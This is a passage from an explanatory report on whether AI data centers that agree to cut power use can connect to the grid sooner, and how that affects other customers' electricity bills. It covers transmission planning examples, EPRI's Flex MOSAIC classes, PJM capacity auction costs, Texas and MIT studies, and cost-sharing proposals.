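Data centers have much less of a track record. Norris and colleagues cite 2012 field studies by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. But Farmer and colleagues report that in 2024 a Department of Energy advisory board could not find any data centers that were adjusting their operations to the grid in response to economic incentives. Google has since signed the contracts described earlier, but there is not yet a public record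 of how they work in emergencies.

Cryptocurrency miners have done more. Norris and colleagues write that Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin miner in Texas, reported cutting its load by as much as 95% at times of peak demand, and that in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining. This shows that a large computing site can cut nearly all its load on request, but it is weak evidence that AI data centers would do so, because an hour of mining is worth far less than an hour of training or serving a model.

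### The lesson of Order 2222

Charles River Associates thinks the enthusiasm for flexible data centers resembles the earlier episode of FERC Order 2222. The order, issued in September 2020, required grid operators to let groups of small devices, such as home batteries, rooftop solar panels and smart thermostats, compete in wholesale markets. Operators had 270 days to comply. California's operator complied in November 2024, and those in New England and New York were aiming for late 2026. PJM will not admit these groups of devices to its capacity market until the 2028/29 delivery year, and SPP proposed a date in 2030.

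Few new resources have appeared, even where the formal barriers were removed. Charles River Associates argues that the order never settled how planners could depend on devices that customers own and local utilities can override. Grid operators responded by requiring more detailed metering and setting size limits, which made participation safer but less common. The firm expects the same caution toward data centers and warns that flexibility is a risk rather than a resource if planners cannot verify or enforce it.

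A data center campus is much easier to verify than thousands of thermostats. It has one owner and one contract, and a few meters can record everything it draws from the grid. If it connects directly to the transmission system, there is no local distribution utility to override a call to cut demand. PJM's older demand response programs, which supply about 7 GW from thousands of business sites, are a better precedent than Order 2222 because they have established measurement rules.

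But a single campus is a more concentrated risk than many small devices. Suppose a million devices are each supposed to provide one kilowatt, and each fails independently one time in ten. The grid gets close to 900 MW nearly every time. A 1,000 MW campus with the same failure rate has a 10% chance of providing nothing and otherwise provides the full amount. Planners already deal with this risk from large nuclear reactors, which can also stop without warning, but they would have to hold enough reserves to cover the loss.

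The comparison with Order 2222 is more persuasive about how long the change could take. The terms Charles River Associates wants, including a maximum draw, a guaranteed response time and financial penalties, are simple to write for one campus but harder to get a regional market to accept. In 2025, PJM proposed letting some new large loads connect without anyone buying capacity for them, then withdrew the proposal. Georgia Power, by contrast, needs to convince only the state commission when it counts OpenAI's 1,000 MW in its own resource plan.

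## Counting flexible demand when planning the connection

A data center campus may have to wait years for a power line even if planners count its promise to cut power use when they decide how many power plants to build. Whether it needs the line depends on what would happen if existing equipment failed.

### When a line fails

Engineers plan the grid to keep working after the loss of any one major line, transformer or power plant, a rule they call N-1. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, serve a district whose demand peaks at 600 MW, and a 1,000 MW campus applies to connect. Together the lines can easily carry the new peak of 1,600 MW. If one fails, the district needs 600 MW of the other's 1,000 MW, which leaves 400 MW for the campus.

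If the campus wants firm service for its full demand, engineers will find a 600 MW overload and conclude that the district needs a third line. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a major transmission upgrade takes five to seven years, while building a data center and extending ordinary service to it takes two. On that schedule, the campus could be ready years before the line.

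If the campus makes a binding commitment to shed 600 MW, engineers still model it drawing 1,000 MW while both lines work, but they reduce its draw to 400 MW when they remove a line from the model. The other line then carries exactly 1,000 MW, so there is no overload to fix, and the campus can open once its own substation is ready. In practice, the engineers would want some margin in case the campus shed only 590 MW.

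US utilities rarely offer such a study, according to Farmer and colleagues. FERC's standard terms for network service, which gives a customer use of the whole transmission system, also have no interruptible version. Con Edison set some precedent for avoiding upgrades this way when it deferred a major substation upgrade in Brooklyn and Queens with measures that included flexible demand.

### Cutting before a failure or after it

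The campus could always keep its demand low enough that losing a line would do no harm. In the example, it could draw only 400 MW when the district's demand peaked. If the district averaged 350 MW over the year, the campus could average only 650 MW and would never reach 1,000 MW.

If the campus cut demand only after a line failed, it could run at full power whenever both lines were working. Suppose one line or the other is out of service for 20 hours a year. Cutting 600 MW for all of those hours would reduce the campus's electricity use by 12,000 MWh, or about 0.14% of its annual maximum.

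Cutting demand only after a line fails is better for the campus, but the campus then has to respond very quickly. When one line fails, the other suddenly carries 1,600 MW, 60% above its limit. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it, blacking out the district. Lines can usually exceed their normal limit briefly. If this one could carry 1,200 MW for 15 minutes, the campus would have to shed 400 MW almost at once and another 200 MW within those 15 minutes.

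The cluster in the London trial took about a minute to cut its power by 40%. That may be too slow for the campus, and the cut is too small. Researchers at the University of Chicago also estimate that data centers mainly serving user requests could credibly commit to adjusting about 40% of their demand. To shed 60%, the campus would probably need batteries or generators as well. Batteries could cover the first few minutes while software paused jobs, but if a storm brought down the line, the campus might have to run on less power for days. It would also have to cut its demand before the utility took a line out for maintenance.

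Data centers need to cut demand in advance less often on a real grid that has more paths for power to take. Brancucci and colleagues added a 500 MW data center to a model of one PJM utility's network and simulated every hour of a year. They identified the failures that would cause problems, then reran the simulation with limits that prevented them. At the four sites with too little transmission capacity, the data center had to reduce its draw from the grid for only 7 to 35 hours a year.

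### When too much demand disappears

A campus can also disrupt the grid by cutting its demand by more than operators expect. Power plants have to match demand from second to second. If a large load suddenly disconnects, they briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and the local voltage rise. Other equipment may then disconnect to avoid damage, which spreads the disturbance.

Data centers can drop off the grid by accident. A line fault causes a brief dip in voltage, and a data center's protective systems may respond by switching the whole site to backup power. According to Luminary Strategies' *Four Types of Flexibility to Make AI Loads a Compatible Dinner Guest* (2025), the grid isn't built to lose 400 MW of AI load in an instant. In the two-line example, the grid could lose a line and 1,000 MW of demand at nearly the same moment. Planners who expect this have to include the sudden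 loss of the campus's demand among the failures the grid must survive.

Luminary Strategies recommends that data centers stay connected through minor disturbances and reduce their demand at a controlled rate, using batteries to smooth the change. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* similarly recommends that policymakers update large-load connection requirements to prevent cascading outages. But if a line is overloaded, there may not be time for a gradual reduction. The contract therefore needs to set both a minimum and a maximum speed for the reduction, and engineers have to test how the reduction affects voltage.

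### Temporary and permanent non-firm service

Farmer and colleagues call a temporary commitment to cut demand a "bridge." In the example, the campus would open with 400 MW of firm service and 600 MW of non-firm service, then move to firm service for all 1,000 MW once the utility had built the third line. The campus would open years earlier, but the utility would still have to build the line.

With permanent non-firm service, the utility doesn't build the line at all. This saves more money and avoids the risk of building it for a campus that later closes. Farmer and colleagues suggest that, in return, the customer might pay lower transmission charges and post less financial security.

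A permanent arrangement may become harder to maintain as the district grows. If the district's own peak rises to 700 MW, a line failure leaves only 300 MW for the campus. The contract must specify in advance whether the campus has to shed the extra 100 MW or someone has to pay for more capacity.

Luminary Strategies describes another option, in which a site declares a maximum draw from the grid and never exceeds it, even as its computing grows. The campus in the example could take 400 MW of firm service and supply the other 600 MW itself. Planners wouldn't have to rely on the campus to respond to a failure, but the campus would have to run its own power plant all year to avoid cuts that might last only 20 hours.

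The Netherlands has gone further with non-firm connections. According to Luminary Strategies, the Dutch regulator lets grid companies overbook their capacity by up to 10% for ordinary assets and up to 50% for flexible ones. The companies must also offer non-firm connections, under one set of national rules. In the US, many utilities and regulators would have to agree on something similar.

### Why location matters

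Brancucci and colleagues tested six sites within about 125 miles of each other, adding a data center at one site at a time. They gave the sites animal names to conceal their locations.

| Site | Firm power available (MW) | Hours of cuts a year | Largest cut (MW) | Longest cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 | 7 | 109 | 4 |
| Whale | 322 | 11 | 113 | 4 |
| Pony | 314 | 13 | 121 | 5 |
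| Hare | 154 | 35 | 281 | 16 |
| Shark and Snake | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A map of power lines would have predicted these results poorly. Pony is at a junction of two 230-kilovolt lines but had twice as much firm power available as Hare, which is at a junction of four. Shark and Snake, at major substations near large power plants, needed no cuts, so flexibility would not shorten a developer's wait for lines there.

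The results somewhat understate how deep the cuts could be, because the simulated data center never drew more than about 435 MW of the 500 MW it requested. At the full 500 MW, the largest cuts would have been about 65 MW deeper.

A cut in demand relieves a line only if it reduces the power flowing over that line. In the two-line example, another campus 100 miles away could cut its demand by a gigawatt without relieving the district's lines. That cut might still be very useful on an evening when the whole region was short of generation. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that such shortages would require about 32 hours of cuts a year at every site, on top of the cuts needed for local lines.

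Farmer and colleagues therefore want separate commitments for line overloads and generation shortages. But one contract could contain both commitments where the same organization handles both problems, as Georgia Power does. Georgia Power hasn't named a line or transformer that OpenAI's 1,000 MW would make unnecessary.

Brancucci and colleagues want utilities to share data on how much spare capacity each location has at different times, which could help developers avoid sites where the grid is weak. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal to replace the system in which developers choose a site and then wait years to learn whether the grid can supply it.

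Utilities may also be able to carry more power on existing lines by using dynamic line rating, which adjusts a line's limit to the weather. Wind and cold air let a line carry more power without overheating. When Brancucci and colleagues added this to their model, Koala needed no cuts even with 700 MW of demand, and Hare's cuts fell to three hours a year. At those sites, weather sensors might help more than any commitment from the data center to cut its demand. However, the estimate used old weather data, and a utility would need a more detailed study.

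### Delays that remain

A flexible campus still draws its full 1,000 MW for most of the year, so its substation needs transformers and circuit breakers as large as a firm customer's, and they take just as long to arrive. Agee writes in *Powering the AI Factory* that a campus on a new site commonly takes five to seven years from its connection request to full operation. If transformers took four years to arrive and a new line took six, flexibility would save two years because the campus would not have to wait for the line.

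Flexible data centers also still need land-use and construction permits. Farmer and colleagues add that some network upgrades are unavoidable because the grid has to remain stable after various failures, some of them obscure. A campus that reduces its demand on a line may still need equipment to control voltage.

The equipment that makes a campus flexible can also cause delays. In EPRI Journal's *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (2026), EPRI's Irene Danti Lopez says that on-site batteries affect land requirements and permitting. A developer who decides to add batteries later may not have room for them.

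### Flex MOSAIC

Danti Lopez also described utilities repeatedly asking data center developers what flexibility they could provide, and the developers asking in return what the utilities were looking for. In March 2026, EPRI launched Flex MOSAIC, a voluntary classification meant to help the two sides agree. More than 70 utilities, grid operators, technology companies and other organizations worked on it.

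*Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response* (Rahkonen, 2026) describes the five classes and the equipment that could meet them. Classes C and D also include the requirements of A and B.

| Class | Notice | Longest cut | Use per year | Equipment that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One day | 5 hours | About 1% (88 hours) | Flexible computing, batteries, some backup generators |
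| B | One day | 5 hours | Up to 5% (438 hours) | Flexible computing, batteries, low-emission generators |
| C | One day | Over 24 hours | Up to 10% (876 hours) | On-site gas power, some flexible computing |
| D | 5 minutes | 2 hours | Up to 8% (701 hours) | Batteries, some flexible computing, on-site gas power |
| E | 5 minutes | Over 24 hours | Over 30% | Full-time on-site or shared power plants |

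Class A would cover the line constraints at Koala, Whale and Pony. Hare's 16-hour cut would require Class C, but a Class C customer might be cut for 876 hours a year, 25 times as many as Hare needs. None of the classes fits the two-line example if the campus waits for a failure before reducing its load, because the shortest notice is five minutes and the load may have to drop within seconds.

The classes also don't yet specify how many megawatts a customer can shed. Rahkonen reported in June that EPRI's working group was still discussing how deep the cuts should be and how quickly demand should fall. EPRI's demonstration tool gives Class A to a data center with 20% flexible computing. For the campus in the example, 20% would be 200 MW, a third of what it has to shed, so an engineer would need to know the megawatts as well as the class.

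EPRI Journal suggests that a utility reviewing a Class C customer would know how to model it and how much weight to give its flexibility. This depends on performance tests and on controls that let operators call for a cut in the customer's demand. For now, EPRI's *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC Framework* (2026) more modestly describes the classification as a way to start the discussion between a customer and a utility.

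In an open letter, EPRI asks utilities to use the framework, developers to design for it, and regulators to create ways for flexible customers to connect. The letter does not commit anyone to a connection date, and EPRI describes the framework as non-binding. EPRI planned to publish a final version by October 2026. EPRI's *Inside Flex MOSAIC* now includes a white paper and a guide to how existing programs fit the classes, but still lists a tool for evaluating individual sites as "coming soon."

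### Offering a connection in return

In CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, Sharma Frank proposes a "Flexibility Compact." A data center would follow a mandatory plan to reduce its demand during peak hours and emergencies in return for a faster or larger connection. Utilities would publish their requirements so that developers could bring a plan to meet them to the first study meeting. The reduction could come from software, batteries or generators, as long as meter readings confirmed it.

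Emerald AI and the data center developers that Sharma Frank advises would benefit from this arrangement. Still, the proposal is stronger than one based on voluntary demand response, because an engineer can't leave a power line out of a plan on the chance that a customer will accept payment to use less power.

In the proposal that OpenAI commented on in December 2025, the Department of Energy suggested that FERC expedite connection studies for large customers that agree to curtailment. A faster study does not necessarily lead to a faster connection. If engineers still assume that the campus will draw 1,000 MW after a line fails, the developer will only learn sooner that it has to wait six years. In their analysis of the proposal, Farmer and colleagues argue that FERC should also require the study to reflect the customer's commitment to curtail.

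They cite a precedent in FERC's rules for generators. Engineers must already use assumptions that reflect how a proposed battery will charge, if the customer asks them to. For data centers, a rule would need to define what triggers a cut, how much notice the customer gets and any annual limit on cuts. Developers told the team they would be much more willing to accept curtailment if they knew these terms in advance, because they often have to raise billions of dollars.

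FERC would also have to decide which projects connect first. Most utilities have no formal queue for large customers in which flexible projects could move ahead. If developers got the same priority for promising to shed 5% of their demand as for promising to shed 60%, most would presumably promise 5%.

### What worries planners

Planners worry most about enforcement. Sharma Frank acknowledges that planners won't grant service based on promises they can't verify, and that neither side has all the tools needed to hold a data center to its modeled behavior. If the campus in the example failed to respond, a fine would not prevent a blackout in the district.

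The best answer is the utility-controlled switch mentioned earlier as an alternative to fines. It would have to work automatically when a line failed, with a backup in case the first signal didn't get through. The switch costs more than a contract clause, but probably much less than a power line.

The modeling is also harder. A traditional study can concentrate on a few stressed hours, but a utility has to simulate the whole year to tell a customer how often it will face cuts. Brancucci and colleagues say utilities already have the data and tools for this, but they mainly studied one new data center at a time. If several flexible campuses share a line, the utility also has to decide whether they all cut in proportion or the newest customer cuts first.

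The first studies of flexible campuses may therefore take longer than ordinary ones. EPRI hopes that standard classes will reduce the custom work. An EPRI paper by Santen outlines a method for comparing flexible and inflexible data centers by class, including their effects on particular parts of the grid. The method is meant to complement later connection studies, so engineers would still have to examine each site.

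Planners may also fear that a non-firm customer won't stay non-firm. Rahkonen writes that most data center operators prefer firm power from the first day. Once a campus is running and has customers, its owner has a strong reason to press for firm service, perhaps with support from local officials who don't want to lose the campus. The utility might then have to build the line after all, at a higher price and with less time.

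A contract can reduce that pressure. For temporary service, it can name the upgrade, require the customer to pay for it, and provide for cuts until the work is finished. For permanent service, it can require a new application and a new study before the customer gets any more firm power. A company could still lobby, but other customers would at least have a signed agreement to cite.

### How much time flexibility could save

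Brancucci and colleagues give the most detailed estimate, concluding that a flexible data center could reach full operation three to five years sooner. They modeled how often the data center would have to cut its demand, but they assumed that an ordinary connection takes two years and major upgrades take five to seven. Their estimate is the difference between those times. If the substation extended the ordinary connection to four years, the data center would reach full operation only one to three years sooner.

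The estimate also depends on the data center finding its own generating capacity. The team assumed each 500 MW data center could contract for about 2,000 MW of new solar within two years. It would need that much because PJM counts only about 6% of a solar farm's rating toward capacity needs. Even then, Koala would need an on-site gas plant. Google funded the study, and two of the organizations that carried it out, Camus and encoord, make software for planning flexible connections.

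Neither this estimate nor the illustrative one by Kim and colleagues measures how much sooner a real campus connected because it agreed to cut its demand.

The closest measured evidence is about power plants. Texas lets them connect without first guaranteeing that the grid can carry all their output, then limits their production when lines are full. Farmer and colleagues cite data from 2018 to 2024 showing that Texas generators moved from application to connection agreement substantially faster than those in other regions. This suggests that accepting some curtailment can shorten the process, but a power plant that has to stop producing loses sales, while a data center may have to interrupt service to its customers.

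Data on generators can also appear in discussions of data centers. EPRI Journal cites an average wait of 4.5 years when describing the delays large customers face. GridLab gives nearly the same figure, 55 months, as the average wait for a new generator.

A utility could measure the benefit of counting flexibility by studying the same campus twice, once with fully firm service and once with the promised cut in demand, and publishing both connection dates.

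## Effects on other customers' bills

If a data center campus's flexibility saves a utility from building a power plant, the savings don't automatically go to other customers. They gain from the campus if it pays more than the cost it adds to the system, and lose if it pays less. That cost includes new plants and lines, and any rise in the market price everyone pays for power.

EPRI instead compares the long-run cost of serving new demand with the system's average cost. If the campus pays the average price, this comparison shows whether other customers' bills will rise or fall. But large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do, so a campus could cost less than average to serve and still raise other customers' bills.

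OpenAI argues that steady demand spreads the fixed costs of plants and lines over more sales, and that flexibility helps the grid at the peak. The first argument is about how much the campus pays, and the second is about how much it costs to serve. The memo hosted by CloudHQ calls load factor (how steady demand is) and flexibility "analytically distinct."

### A worked example

A 1,000 MW campus that runs at 90% of its maximum on average buys about 7.9 billion kWh a year. If each kWh brings in 5 cents more than the fuel and other running costs of supplying it, the campus contributes $394 million a year to the utility's fixed costs.

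If serving the campus adds $500 million a year in fixed costs and the campus pays $394 million, other customers have to pay the remaining $106 million. If those customers buy a total of 80 TWh a year, this adds 0.13 cents per kWh, or $1.32 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. If flexibility lowers the added cost to $300 million, the campus pays $94 million more than the cost of serving it, and the same household saves $1.18 a month.

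| Campus | Added fixed cost ($ million a year) | Campus's contribution ($ million a year) | Effect on other customers ($ million a year) | Change in a 1,000 kWh monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 500 | 394 | Pay 106 more | +$1.32 |
| Flexible, large saving | 300 | 394 | Gain 94 | –$1.18 |
| Flexible, smaller saving | 428 | 394 | Pay 34 more | +$0.43 |

The cuts themselves barely reduce the campus's contribution. If the campus cut its demand by 400 MW for 50 hours a year, it would buy 20,000 MWh less and contribute $1 million less.

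The $200 million saving is generous, though. Georgia Power's new plants cost about $1.6 million per megawatt. If a utility recovers a tenth of that from customers each year, it would have to avoid building 1,250 MW of plants, more than the whole campus needs, to save $200 million a year. Flexibility could save that much only if it also avoided an expensive power line. The last row of the table shows a case where the campus can cut 400 MW and the utility avoids about 450 MW of plants, including reserves. That saves about $72 million a year, which isn't enough to prevent a loss for other customers.

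Even if the campus offered no flexibility, the utility could protect other customers by raising the campus's contribution to 6.3 cents per kWh. Flexibility can reduce the total cost, but the campus's rate determines how much of it other customers pay.

### Prices through 2024

The best-known support for the fixed-cost argument is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). It compared states' average retail prices from 2019 to 2024. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where demand shrank. A regression that separated the effect of demand growth from other influences on prices confirmed the pattern.

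But data center developers may have chosen states where they expected power to stay cheap. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to rule this out. They needed a factor that affects where data centers are built but doesn't otherwise affect electricity prices, and chose the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Highways presumably matter because fiber-optic cables often follow them. After accounting for population and economic output, they estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. They calculate that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 made the average household's rate 6% lower than it would have been.

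That 6% is hard to believe. Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, so their growth over those five years must have added less than that to total sales. Spreading fixed costs over 4% more sales lowers the average cost by about 4% at most, even if the new customers cause no new costs. The highway plan may also have affected electricity prices in other ways, for instance by attracting factories. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. In a separate comparison of 366 large utilities, Watten and colleagues found that costs generally rose by a smaller percentage than demand.

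Their explanation depends on utilities being able to build new capacity without constraints, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect. Ryan Wiser of Berkeley Lab similarly cautions on the first slide of *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) that the effect "could go either way."

### What has happened since in PJM

Average residential electricity prices rose at more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. The review attributes the increases to causes that differ by region, including rising demand, storm damage, fuel prices and work to strengthen the grid.

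The clearest evidence that data centers can raise bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. The price has been at least $325 in the three auctions since.

Data centers can raise other customers' costs in a capacity auction even when they pay for all the capacity they use, because every buyer pays the same price. Suppose other customers buy 130,000 MW of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, or $4.7 billion a year. If 10,000 MW of new data centers push the price up to $300, the data centers pay $1.1 billion for their own capacity, but everyone else's cost triples to $14.2 billion. Most of the increase goes to the owners of existing power plants.

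Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes an estimated $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the 2028/29 auction to data centers in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026). That is 38% of the cost, although data centers make up only about an eighth of the region's forecast peak. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of the total.

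Monitoring Analytics also calculated the effect on the total wholesale cost of power, which was $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026. Without data centers' effect on capacity prices, it would have been $103.40. For a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month, the difference adds about $11 to each monthly bill if its supplier passes on the whole cost. Utility Dive (2026) reports a slightly lower effect, $10.48 per MWh, from a later report by the monitor, and notes that this excludes data centers' effects on energy prices and transmission.

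These figures don't mean that data centers caused most of the recent rise in PJM's prices. Wholesale power cost $38 more per MWh in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and energy, which is priced separately from capacity, accounted for over 60% of the increase. The monitor's estimate also removes the data centers after the fact. If PJM had never expected them, owners might have closed more old power plants, and capacity might have cost more than the estimate implies.

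Even so, PJM's experience is compatible with the earlier national studies. Before 2025, most utilities could add supply or use spare capacity when a data center arrived. The New Jersey report finds that obstacles outside the market are slowing new plants in PJM, and that investors hesitate because data center growth is uncertain and PJM may change its market rules. When demand rises faster than new plants can be built, higher capacity prices can easily outweigh the benefit of spreading fixed costs.

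Flexible demand should be especially valuable when capacity is short, but one campus may not lower the price. The 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions both ended at a price cap. As long as the shortage is large enough to keep the price there, a flexible campus makes the grid more reliable without making capacity cheaper. Lowering the price would take enough flexible campuses or new plants to end the shortage.

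### A forecast for Texas

Texas has no capacity auction, so new demand affects customers mainly through energy prices and transmission charges. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 announced projects there, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. With 2023 weather, the data centers would raise residential costs from May to October by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. With other years' weather, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

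The estimate assumes that developers build everything they have announced, which is unlikely. Zhou and colleagues stress that it is not a forecast of actual bills. It is more useful for comparing ways to limit the increase. For example, allowing new gas plants beside the data centers reduced the estimated increase to 0.92 cents.

Zhou and colleagues didn't model flexible data centers, but their results suggest when flexibility would help. After the model added plants and lines, prices somewhere in Texas exceeded the $5,000 per MWh cap in only one to three of each season's three-hour periods. If the whole state paid $5,000 per MWh for one of those periods, the season's average price would rise by about $3.40 per MWh. Data centers that cut demand in those hours might prevent some of that increase, but they would do little about the higher cost of generation during the rest of the summer.

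### The MIT estimate of savings

*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025), the MIT working paper that OpenAI cited to FERC, estimates what flexible data centers could save. It uses a model that finds the cheapest combination of power plants to build, retire and run in the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the western grid, which together have 82% of projected US data center demand in 2030. The cases range from data centers that draw constant power to data centers that can move up to 20% of their demand earlier or later by as much as 24 hours.

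*Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026) gives the team's final results. The table compares the most flexible case with no flexibility.

| Region | Annual cost without flexibility ($ billion) | Annual cost with flexibility ($ billion) | Change in cost | Change in CO₂ emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 16.13 | 15.28 | –5.3% | –38.5% |
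| Mid-Atlantic | 30.97 | 29.56 | –4.6% | +4.2% |
| Western grid | 24.48 | 23.80 | –2.8% | –1.8% |

The savings have different causes in each region. In the Mid-Atlantic, flexible data centers reduce the need for new gas plants and allow some coal plants to retire. In Texas, they move work to hours when wind and solar power are cheap. But adding the data centers raises the cost of the Texas system by up to 30%, and flexibility offsets less than a quarter of that increase.

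Flexibility raises emissions in the Mid-Atlantic because the remaining coal plants run more. Without flexibility, these plants reduce their output when solar power is plentiful and increase it in the evening. Flexible data centers even out the demand left for the coal plants, so their average output rises from 50% to 59% of capacity. With a carbon price of $10 a ton, flexibility instead lowers the region's emissions by about 4%.

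Senga and colleagues model the cost of the whole system, not customers' bills, and they assume that moving computing work costs nothing. By the earlier estimate, a four-hour cut of 1,000 MW could cost a campus about $12 million in lost computing if it couldn't do the work later. The model also doesn't limit how much new capacity companies can build by 2030, which is hard to accept given PJM's recent experience.

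The MIT data centers move work whenever it saves money, which could be every day, while OpenAI has promised to reduce demand when the grid is under strain. Cuts on a few days a year could still avoid the need for a new gas plant, but they would miss most of the daily fuel savings. They would also raise or lower emissions much less.

### Who keeps the savings

In the worked example, flexibility can save $200 million a year. Other customers need $106 million of that to break even, which leaves $94 million for the utility to divide between those customers and the campus.

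The utility could pay the campus for being available to cut its demand, or charge it a lower rate. A discount of 1.2 cents per kWh would give the campus the whole $94 million, so other customers would break even. With a larger discount, they would be paying for the campus again. They would still be better off than with an inflexible campus until the discount reached the full $200 million.

Earlier service costs other customers much less than a discount does, and may be worth far more to the campus. At the $4 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 1,000 MW of chips produce about $70 million of computing a day, before subtracting the cost of the chips. Opening two days sooner would be worth more than a year of the discount, and Brancucci and colleagues estimate that service could start years sooner.

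CSIS argues that flexibility at data centers will happen only if policy incentives "create a market" for it. An earlier connection should be enough incentive for a new campus, and a utility that offers this has little reason to pay the campus much as well. Existing data centers are already connected, so utilities would probably have to pay them to be flexible.

The savings may also take time to reach customers. State commissions usually set rates for several years at a time, and a utility that spends less than expected can often keep the difference until the next review. But utilities also earn a profit on what they build, so they may not be eager to avoid building a power plant.

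### Paying twice for the same cut

A campus could be paid twice for the same reduction in demand. Suppose PJM's planners agree to leave 400 MW of a campus's demand out of the forecast because the campus will cut it in an emergency. At $325 per megawatt per day, the campus saves about $47 million a year because nobody has to buy capacity for that demand. If it also sells the same 400 MW into the auction as demand response, it earns roughly another $47 million. Other customers have then paid for 800 MW, although the region has avoided only 400 MW of plants.

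The region would also have less capacity than its planners think, because they would count 800 MW of relief from a campus that can provide only 400 MW. To prevent this, the grid operator has to count each megawatt either as a reduction in the demand forecast or as a resource, and check that no other program has already paid for it. Two payments can still be fair if the campus provides two services that each avoid a separate cost, such as relieving a local line in October and helping with a regional shortage in July.

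A campus that cuts its demand at peak times can also lower its transmission charges. Texas divides transmission costs among customers by how much power each draws at four summer peaks. A data center that cuts its demand then can avoid much of the charge, even if it uses the lines heavily for the rest of the year. Zhou and colleagues estimate that data centers would pay about $820 million of the $2.7 billion annual cost of the new transmission. If data centers were left out of the calculation, a typical household would pay another 0.23 cents per kWh, or $2.27 a month for 1,000 kWh. A 2025 state law requires a review of the method.

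This would be fair if the cuts meant that Texas needed fewer lines. If the state has already built the lines, the cuts only move the cost to other customers.

### If a campus closes or never opens

A stranded cost is the remaining cost of equipment after the customer it was built for has left. If the campus in the example closed after a few years and no new customer replaced it, other customers would have to pay the full $500 million a year in fixed costs, adding $6.25 to the monthly bill for 1,000 kWh. Flexibility can reduce the amount of equipment left unused after a closure. If it had held the added cost to $300 million a year, the increase would be $3.75.

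Suppose the campus has a minimum-payment contract, as OpenAI does in Georgia, set at 80% of its expected contribution, or $315 million a year. If the campus closed, the payments would cover the full $300 million in the flexible case. In the firm case, other customers would still pay $185 million, or $2.31 a month on the same household bill.

The contract also has to last long enough. If a utility spreads the cost of a $1 billion line evenly over 40 years, a 25-year contract like OpenAI's leaves $375 million to recover afterward. Any collateral has to be in place before construction starts, because the campus might never open. The cost recovery agreements in FERC's June 2026 orders have a similar purpose.

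Contracts with individual customers don't remove the risk of paying for an inflated regional forecast. Utility Dive reports that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of PJM's December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built. If some of them don't open in time, customers will have paid more for capacity because of demand that never arrived. The grid would be more reliable that year, but customers probably wouldn't have chosen to pay billions of dollars for the improvement.

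A paper for the California State Assembly calls this danger "ghost load." It finds that data center growth has so far not raised rates in California, and that new data centers reduce bills only when they cover their full marginal and long-term costs.

### Consumer advocates and the industry

Consumer advocates argue that households are already paying for data centers and can't afford it. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, reports that nearly one in five US households is behind on its utility bills, with an average overdue balance of $789. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* cites a projection that growing demand could raise Virginia households' bills by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation.

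The Center for American Progress (2026) proposes a national "fair share" policy to keep the cost of data centers off residential bills, along with a four-year rate freeze that it says would save the average household about $921. That figure covers rate increases from every cause, not just data centers. The group also wants to avoid pushing data centers off the grid, which is sensible because a campus with its own power plant contributes nothing to the fixed costs of the grid its neighbors use.

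The industry replies that steady demand has helped other customers before. CloudHQ's memo relies on the Berkeley Lab research and gives North Dakota as an example. Virginia's experience up to 2024 also supports the industry's case. Data centers use over 20% of the state's electricity, but its rates rose about as much as the national average, according to Watten and colleagues. CloudHQ's memo also says that flexibility can help a utility serve a new data center with only a modest investment.

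That answer is good for a region with spare capacity but much weaker in PJM. Joe Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that PJM was acting as if it were "business as usual" and said this "imposes costs on other customers."

Technology companies have also promised to cover their own costs, and seven of them signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers in March 2026. How much such promises protect other customers depends on what the companies pay for, because a campus that pays every bill it receives can still raise the price of capacity for everyone else. OpenAI's January plan goes further by including the option of paying for new generation. If the new plants open by the time the campus does, the region will be no shorter of power than before, but if they open three years later, other customers could pay higher prices in the meantime.

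Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the regular capacity market and buy power for them in a separate auction. Data centers would then pay for their own shortage. A flexible campus would need to buy less capacity than an inflexible one, so it would keep most of the value of its flexibility. Other customers would no longer pay more when the campus's demand pushed up the price.

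## What federal regulators require of grid operators

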